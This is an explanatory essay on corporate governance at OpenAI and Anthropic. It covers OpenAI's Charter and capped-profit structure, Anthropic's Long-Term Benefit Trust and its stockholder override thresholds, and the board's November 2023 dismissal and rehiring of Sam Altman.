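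Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue their own plan for raising billions and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk in March and April that Altman was planning an investment with a fixed maximum return. When Altman sent him the draft announcement of the new company a year later, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. He complained of a "bait and switch" in October 2022, after reports that OpenAI was worth nearly $20 billion.

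No court has decided which account is right. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk planned to appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### The Charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also promised to cooperate with other institutions, but expected to publish less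 of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

In its most unusual promise, the Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, with the details to be settled case by case. Brockman had given the reasoning in his January email to Musk, where he said that it doesn't matter who wins a race if everyone dies. Hassabis had also once hoped for a single careful project, and the promise made one possible again, even if DeepMind led it.

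The promise was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. Suppose a rival put its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%. OpenAI could keep competing in good faith, and the rival would have no contract to enforce. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome. A lab that believes this will find it hard to recognise when to stand aside, especially once its staff and investors would lose money if it did.

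OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement from OpenAI, and wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before proceeding. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment, but the Charter, which contains it, stayed on OpenAI's website.

### A company under the charity's control

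By early 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars and that donors would not provide them. In *OpenAI LP*, published on 11 March, OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It created a new limited partnership and moved most of its roughly 100 staff there.

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who contribute money or work and share the profits but ordinarily do not manage the business. OpenAI's nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. The nonprofit therefore controlled the company, and investors could not vote to replace the directors.

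The company's main legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. This put the mission ahead of profit, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance the two. All of OpenAI's investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure also let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it.

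Two more rules addressed directors' financial conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at a time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors. The board had eight members in March 2019: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the staff, and five others, including Zilis and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. At most three of the eight could have held stakes. If three did, the other five would have decided on payouts, with three votes making a majority.

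These rules covered financial interests but not other kinds. Altman said in 2022 that he had never owned equity in OpenAI, so he would have counted as a disinterested director, even though a chief executive's reputation and power grow with the company. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, so he would have been overseeing a company in which it had money at risk, even though its gains would not have made him richer.

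OpenAI warned investors in the documents for OpenAI Global, a later company in the structure, that the company "may never make a profit", had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash back into research. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* reproduces the passage. *Smart money*, a September 2023 Economist article, adds that OpenAI told investors to think of their money as closer to a donation.

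Microsoft joined in July 2019, after the first round of investors. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI, though Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license each technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. OpenAI's board, which Microsoft did not appoint, would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google had also depended on when a program counted as AGI, but nobody outside the companies knew who would decide. OpenAI's AGI clause had ended by April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

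Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the computers. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. Musk objected to a condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products, and preferred an arrangement that either side could leave at any time. OpenAI was still using Google's computers in December 2018, when Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft. By September 2023 Microsoft had provided perhaps $13 billion of the $14 billion OpenAI had raised, as well as its computing power, and leaving Microsoft had become far harder than in 2016.

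### The profit cap in numbers

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep it all.

The year before, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times, which would have given the nonprofit another $500 million in the $3 billion case. OpenAI has since grown more than some people expected in 2019, when they thought a limit as high as 100 times would make no practical difference. OPB gives its value in 2026 as $852 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, anyone who invested when the company was worth less than about $8.5 billion would have made more than 100 times their money.

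Later investors had different limits. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* points out that OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each of them, and that Altman described it in 2021 as "single digits now". A hypothetical cap of six would have limited a $10 million investment to $60 million and sent $2.94 billion of the same $3 billion to the nonprofit. The cap seriously restricted these investors, and OpenAI came under pressure to relax it.

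In November 2023 The Economist reported that, after a rule change, the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the cap reaches 120 times after one year, 144 after two and about 619 after ten:

100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619

The table applies both caps to a $10 million investment.

| What the stake would earn without a cap | Investor's return at 100 times | Nonprofit's share at 100 times | Investor's return at 619 times | Nonprofit's share at 619 times |
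|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $800 million | nothing | $800 million | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $6.19 billion | $3.81 billion |

After six increases in the cap, the nonprofit's share of the $3 billion would have fallen from $2 billion to about $14 million. An investor below the cap in 2025 would never reach it if the stake grew by less than 20% a year.

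The report of a 20% rise is probably right, but OpenAI did not confirm the figure. Two months earlier, *Smart money* had reported that OpenAI had loosened its cap by basing it on an annual rate of return, and that it would not disclose the maximum rate. The forum post cites The Information, a technology news site, for the 20% rise as well, and notes that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged it. The increases had little time to matter because OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

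A fair argument for raising the cap each year was that it would compensate investors for waiting. An investor who makes 100 times their money in ten years has earned about 58% a year, but one who waits twenty years for the same sum has earned about 26%. Under a fixed cap, investors can improve their annual return only by getting paid sooner, which is an awkward incentive at a lab that may need to slow down. But OpenAI could have compensated investors for waiting by starting the rising cap at a lower multiple. The reported change instead gave patient investors money that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

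### Why the cap did not make releases safer

OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was partly a safety measure. The company would have less reason to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous if returns were limited.

This can work when the sums are large enough. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly turn a $10 million stake into $600 million, while a reckless one has an even chance of producing $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about the average will prefer it. A cap of 100 times the stake lowers that average to $500 million, and the investor will prefer the cautious plan. If the cap were 619 times the stake, the investor would prefer the reckless plan again, because its $3 billion payout would fall below the cap.

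If both payoffs are ten times smaller, the cautious plan yields $60 million and the reckless one has an even chance of $300 million, or $150 million on average. The investor then prefers the reckless plan, and a cap of $1 billion makes no difference. First-round investors were in this position for as long as their likely returns stayed below 100 times their investment, and in those years they had the same reasons as any other investors to want popular products quickly. *Smart money* describes several occasions on which OpenAI let early staff sell their claims on future profits, so a rise in the company's value could also make employees rich before OpenAI had distributed any profit.

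The cap also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer the gamble. In the first example, with the cap at 100 times, the nonprofit gets nothing from the cautious plan and has a 50% chance of $2 billion from the reckless one. Its directors had no duty to make money, and a conscientious board would have put safety first. But OpenAI had designed the cap to keep enormous profits from tempting the people making decisions, and much of that money would go to the charity whose board had the final say.

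The capped profit rule did not require OpenAI to test a model, delay a launch or tell the directors about one in advance. Reaching the cap gave an investor no extra power over safety. Any restraint on releases had to come from the nonprofit's board, which depended on management for much of its information. The board could dismiss the chief executive if it lost confidence in him, as it did in November 2023.

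## What did Anthropic's founders do differently from OpenAI?

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI almost three years before its board dismissed Altman. Their leader, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of its Charter, according to TIME's May 2024 article on Anthropic's structure. The founders set up their new company as a public benefit corporation, without a charity or a profit cap. In 2023, they gave outside trustees the right to choose a growing number of its directors.

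### What the founders said about leaving

Both sides were polite at the time. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Amodei told OpenAI's staff that he was proud of their work together and they all shared the goal of safe AGI. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding the following May, it listed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 among its team's earlier work and did not criticize OpenAI.

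Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, gave a fuller account on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). They described a "focused research bet" on building large models and studying how to make them safe. Dario said the group had been making this bet inside OpenAI and wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with it in mind. The only hint of a disagreement in these early statements is the wish for less product work.

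Later accounts put more weight on trust. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei had wanted to build a more trusted model. TIME's profile *Inside Anthropic* (2024) cited someone who had spoken to Amodei in 2020 and said Amodei distrusted Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei would say only that he and his co-founders trusted one another.

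Amodei was blunter in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted that AI would keep improving with more computing power and data, but that his group did not feel they were serious about building it safely. In another 2025 interview, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's top managers had kept the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases to themselves, and that working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere" could not succeed. Business Today (2026) reported that by June 2026 he saw no reason to argue with people whom he did not trust and whose vision he did not share.

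The later statements come from the head of OpenAI's main rival, who has an interest in the contrast. The polite early statements also prove little, because people who leave a job seldom criticize their employer in its own announcement. The two accounts are compatible, since distrust of OpenAI's managers would be a good reason to want a separate lab. The best evidence that the distrust existed in 2020 is TIME's anonymous source, who spoke years later.

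In all these interviews, Amodei complained about the people running OpenAI, not about the charity's control of the company or the profit cap.

### Why they chose a PBC

The founders explained why they preferred a public benefit corporation to an ordinary corporation more clearly than they explained why they rejected a charity. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the main attraction was flexibility. Anthropic could focus on research at first and sell products later, under a legal form that investors already understood.

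The founders' strategy gave them a reason not to set up Anthropic as a charity. Morley and colleagues write that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. That would take a great deal of investment, and investors would expect a profit. OpenAI had reached much the same view of its costs by 2019, but it was already a charity and had to create a company beneath the charity. Anthropic could start as a company, so it had no charitable mission for an attorney general to supervise and no charity to receive profits above a cap. When asked in 2022 how Anthropic would share a huge windfall, Dario Amodei said it was working on programmes but had nothing to announce.

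Daniela Amodei said that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) would help if Anthropic found a new language model's outputs unsafe and delayed its release to do more research. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation might sue over the lost revenue, but a PBC's directors would have legal protection. She overstated the law when she added that public benefit would take priority in any conflict with profit, because Delaware only requires directors to balance the two. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the form more accurately to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate".

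Dario Amodei thought a legal form might matter most for telling investors and employees what to expect, so they wouldn't be surprised if the company held a model back.

### Why a PBC was not enough

Anthropic added the Trust, which it announced in September 2023, because a PBC's directors still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic's argument drew on the economic concept of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over how their dealings with it affect them, but members of the public harmed by its product have no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, from national security risks to threats to humanity, and thought that law and custom had not yet adapted to them.

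Anthropic created a new kind of stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had votes but no financial stake in the share price. Anthropic meant the Trust to step in only in extreme cases, because it thought profit and the mission usually agreed in everyday business. For instance, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then release one first.

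Anthropic announced the Trust two months before OpenAI's board crisis, so the crisis cannot have prompted it. The documents for Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, and the company spent the time in between looking for weaknesses in the design. When Anthropic announced its Series C funding round in May 2023, it said it had spent the past year refining its governance. Amodei discussed the Trust by name that August with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He told TIME that OpenAI's crisis only made him more confident in the approach.

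### The trustees and their shares

The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. Its five initial trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Anthropic published their names the day it announced the Trust, whereas Google and DeepMind never published the names of their Ethics Board's members.

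None of the five initial trustees could have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose them after a year-long search. The trustees would then elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say short terms make trustees answer to their peers regularly. Short terms also make it easy for a majority to drop a colleague who keeps objecting.

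The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only it can hold and which carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. The shares have almost no economic value, since there are few of them and they have only a small claim on the company's money. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, although it may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly excessive cost. This written right was a sensible addition to what OpenAI's directors had, though it helps only trustees who know what to ask for.

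### From one seat to three

When Anthropic announced the Trust, its board had four members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser for the first-round investors, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which had led the Series C round. The Trust would fill a new fifth seat and later gain the right to fill Muehlhauser's and Daniela Amodei's seats. Investors in preferred stock, the kind companies usually sell in funding rounds, would keep one of the remaining two seats, and holders of voting common stock would keep the other.

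Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with Delaware, the Trust would gain its third board seat, and with it a majority, by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company met the funding condition first, which brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

| When the right began | Directors the Trust could elect | What those directors could do if they voted together |
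|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | Argue and vote, but lose to the other four |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Win with one ally, or block a change to the Trust's powers in the certificate |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Win an ordinary board vote, including one to dismiss the chief executive |

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes the rule behind the blocking power in the second row. Changing the Trust's powers in the certificate required the support of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, so any two could block a change. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, obtained the certificate from Delaware in June 2024.

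The Trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Muehlhauser stepped down at the same time, so the board still had four members.

The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. For example, AI Lab Watch reports that from July 2024 the certificate required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he was unsure how much that would burden the company.

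Five days' notice lets the trustees object and replace the directors they elect, but it does not give them a veto. With two of the five seats, they could not have stopped a sale that the other three directors wanted, but with three they probably could have, if they had replacements ready.

### Why investors could undo the Trust

The trustees' powers could change in three ways. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Investors could also change the powers without the trustees' consent, through an override that Anthropic called a "failsafe".

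The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not want anyone to bypass it when the stakes were high, but they also wanted a way to correct the experiment if it went wrong. Trustees who choose their own successors might, for example, become incompetent or pursue a private cause. As a compromise, the designers let stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but required a larger majority as the Trust gained board seats. By then Anthropic would know more about how the Trust worked, and its AI would be more powerful.

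The override also helped Anthropic raise money. Amodei told Patel that every traditional investor looked at the Trust, and some were alarmed that a "body of random people" might steer the company against shareholders' interests. Morley and colleagues say the override protects stockholders. Fried and Reiter later judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) says the key difference between the two structures is investors' power to end the arrangement.

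### How the design compares with OpenAI's

| | OpenAI from 2019 | Anthropic from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission guardian | The charity's board, which also had the final say over the company | Trustees, who elect directors but do not run the company |
| Legal priority | The Charter came before profit | Directors balance profit, the mission and the people affected |
| Choice of guardians | Directors chose directors | The company chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
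| Guardians' money | A minority of directors could hold stakes | Trustees can hold none, but directors can |
| Investors' voice | No vote on directors | One seat for Series C and later investors |
| Limit on returns | A capped profit | None |
| Investor override | None | A supermajority of stockholders |
| Outside enforcement | The state attorney general | The company and some long-standing stockholders |

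OpenAI's rules were stricter on paper. Anthropic's founders gave up that strictness in exchange for an overseer with no financial interest and a structure that investors were less likely to fight. The trade makes sense if a strict rule will fail once enough investors and employees want it gone.

Anthropic also separated two jobs, with trustees guarding the mission and directors supervising the business. OpenAI's directors did both, so a dispute about safety could immediately become a dispute about who ran the company. Anthropic's trustees would have to choose directors and then rely on them to act. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also slows the trustees' response to a real emergency.

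During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Israel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. One of his reasons, TIME explained, was that even directors elected by the Trust owe duties to stockholders. The reassurance was safe enough at the time, because the Trust had not yet elected anyone, but it is doubtful as a description of the finished design. Directors of ordinary corporations also owe duties to stockholders, and they regularly dismiss chief executives. Three directors who had lost confidence in Amodei could have removed him, and the business judgment rule would probably have protected them.

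Neither Anthropic's design nor OpenAI's reduced the need for money. By May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. Amodei called this "worlds apart" from OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which entitled Microsoft to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still inadequate for AGI. He said a lab determined to stay at the frontier might one day have to accept a big technology company's terms or collapse.

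### Was the Trust powerless?

On 27 May 2024, Stein-Perlman set out the main case against the design in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic often cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety before profit, but it had not published the Trust Agreement, the contract that defines the trustees' powers. It had said that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large that supermajority had to be. If the threshold was low, and Amazon and Google held many of the votes, a few investors might be able to abolish the Trust as soon as they disliked one of its decisions. They might not even need to vote, since trustees who knew this could happen might avoid decisions those investors opposed.

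Stein-Perlman also suspected that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad. He objected to the secrecy, but he did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to check it.

Anthropic answered part of this within days. It announced Kreps's election, and Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not vote on an override. The Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, carried no votes either. TIME also reported when the Trust would gain its second and third seats, and Stein-Perlman wrote that he no longer cared about seeing the exact milestones. But he now wanted to know who did hold the votes, and how that might change.

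The certificate supplied the missing thresholds. An override needed stockholder approval, which could be obtained by two routes. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat. Before then, one route required 75% of all voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares. The other required a simple majority in each of three groups: the founders' voting common stock, the first-round (Series A) investors, and the other investors with voting preferred stock. After the change, the first route required 85%, and the second required 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

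Suppose a company with the same rules has 1,000 votes, of which the founders hold 500, Series A investors 100 and other investors 400. Under the early rules, an override needs 750 votes by the first route but only 503 by the second: 251 from the founders, 51 from Series A investors and 201 from other investors. Under the later rules, the two routes need 850 and 725 votes. An override under the early rules was therefore much easier than getting 75% of the votes, provided the founders wanted it.

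Overriding the Trust was much harder without the founders' support. One of the two routes always needs the founders, and they can block the other with more than 25% of the votes under the early rules or more than 15% under the later ones. Excluding Amazon and Google kept two powerful companies out of the vote, but it also left the decision to fewer people, with the founders prominent among them. An override was therefore more likely to come from founders and investors acting together than from investors alone. These rules protect the Trust better from outsiders than from the executives it is supposed to oversee.

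The second route, unlike the first, also gave the Series A investors a veto, which would pass to anyone who bought their shares. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led that round, and its investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed as one of OpenAI's five overseers.

Changing the certificate required the agreement of four of the five directors as well as stockholders' votes. Once the Trust elected three directors, at least two of them would have to support any change that weakened the Trust, and the trustees could replace any who seemed willing. This strong protection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman wondered whether the statement referred to the unpublished Trust Agreement instead. Morley and colleagues write that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and related contracts all use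 the same amendment process, which suggests that the same stockholder thresholds applied to all of them. This does not show whether the 75% director vote also applied to all of them.

Stein-Perlman found nothing alarming in the certificate, which he called "a small positive update", and later tentatively came to think that the stockholder thresholds were reasonable. His remaining worry in June 2024 was the Trust Agreement, especially the clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce it. Delaware's purpose trust statute permits such clauses, but outsiders could not tell whether this one allowed more than suits against trustees who break the rules, because they could not read its wording.

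Some readers thought Stein-Perlman was wrong to focus on the Trust. One commenter argued that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions if they expected the Trust or the staff to pause development for months, so the investors must have had the real power. Another answered that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything. Ozzie Gooen, replying to Stein-Perlman on another forum, thought outsiders should expect governance structures like this to be mediocre until they saw considerable evidence otherwise, even if such evidence was hard to provide. Stein-Perlman had suggested providing some without publishing the Trust Agreement, by letting an independent auditor read it and report what it allowed.

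## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. By the next Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. No court, regulator or shareholder overruled the directors, who still had the legal power to dismiss Altman when they reversed their decision.

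### The board and its powers

The Economist listed six directors on OpenAI's board. Three were founders who worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had eight members in March 2019. Several, including Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, had since left, and the remaining directors had not brought the board back to eight.

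Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board, so all the independent directors had to vote for it and they also needed Sutskever's vote. On a board of eight, they would have needed a fifth vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam".

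In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If Brockman had agreed, the three founders would have needed only one more vote to remove her.

Investors had no say in who sat on the board, and Confino (2023) pointed out that even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, could not tell the board what to do. Microsoft had a contractual right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its sale of OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), but this right gave it no vote on who ran the company.

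The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission and could dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony describes ordinary nonprofit law.

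### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and many of the messages that followed.

The board announced the decision on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that research director Jakub Pachocki and two others had also left.

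Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning and could not reverse the decision, but he could try to hire the people it had upset. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff were free to accept.

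Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme situations in which that was true, but did not think this was one of them.

The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI three years earlier because they distrusted its managers. Sutskever remembered a call on Saturday or Sunday with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a plan for Anthropic to join OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had contacted the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were more receptive, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

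D'Angelo was meanwhile looking for new directors whom both sides could accept. On Sunday, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected the latest proposal and needed to prepare a "plan b". By then Murati had rehired Altman, and D'Angelo knew she had. An interim chief executive can ordinarily hire staff, but only the board could give Altman his old job back. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. They also issued a statement standing by their decision to dismiss Altman.

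On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed it, and Murati was the first. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had put his name to the dismissal. That morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign". On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman.

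### The case against Altman

Toner testified that the directors had no single cause for dismissing Altman. She said they used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" to mean problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony alongside his denial.

Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that the board learned of it on social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Zilis, then still a director, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern.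 Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers called her as a witness, but her account matches Toner's.

Other complaints were about safety procedures and money. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. His ownership may not have broken OpenAI's 2019 conflict rules, which covered stakes in OpenAI itself, but the directors could not judge whether it created a conflict of interest until they knew about it.

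McCauley said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that they were hearing of others at OpenAI who copied his dishonesty. When she joined in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to resist investors. By 2023 she doubted that the board was exercising meaningful oversight, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

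Sutskever made the longest written case against Altman, in a 52-page memo he compiled at the request of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo in particular. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also argued that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. Sutskever thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

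The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated a claim that Altman had lost his previous job, at Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He named people the directors might want to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He also described a disagreement over whether OpenAI's internal safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, but admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but did not say that any new fact had changed his mind about Altman.

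One of Sutskever's complaints about Altman involved Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. While still at OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, and thought he should have rejected them outright. This suggests that some of Sutskever's complaints were about indecision more than deceit.

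Murati had put her complaints in writing in September 2022 and apparently gave them to Altman. She described constant panic and shifting priorities, and wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there. Yet she testified that her concerns were entirely about management and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. The directors had therefore based much of their case on a witness who disagreed with their conclusion, and they then chose her to replace him.

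### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". According to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), he called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal" and said he could have had an easier and richer life at Microsoft but came back for the mission and the people. He could also fairly complain that nobody had put the accusations to him first. The jury decided Musk's case on timing (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Daily Journal, 2026), so it made no finding on Altman's honesty.

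The closest thing to a neutral judgement is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review found that they had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

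WilmerHale also found that the directors' announcement had accurately described their reasons. This is evidence that the directors were sincere, but it does not establish that Altman had misled them.

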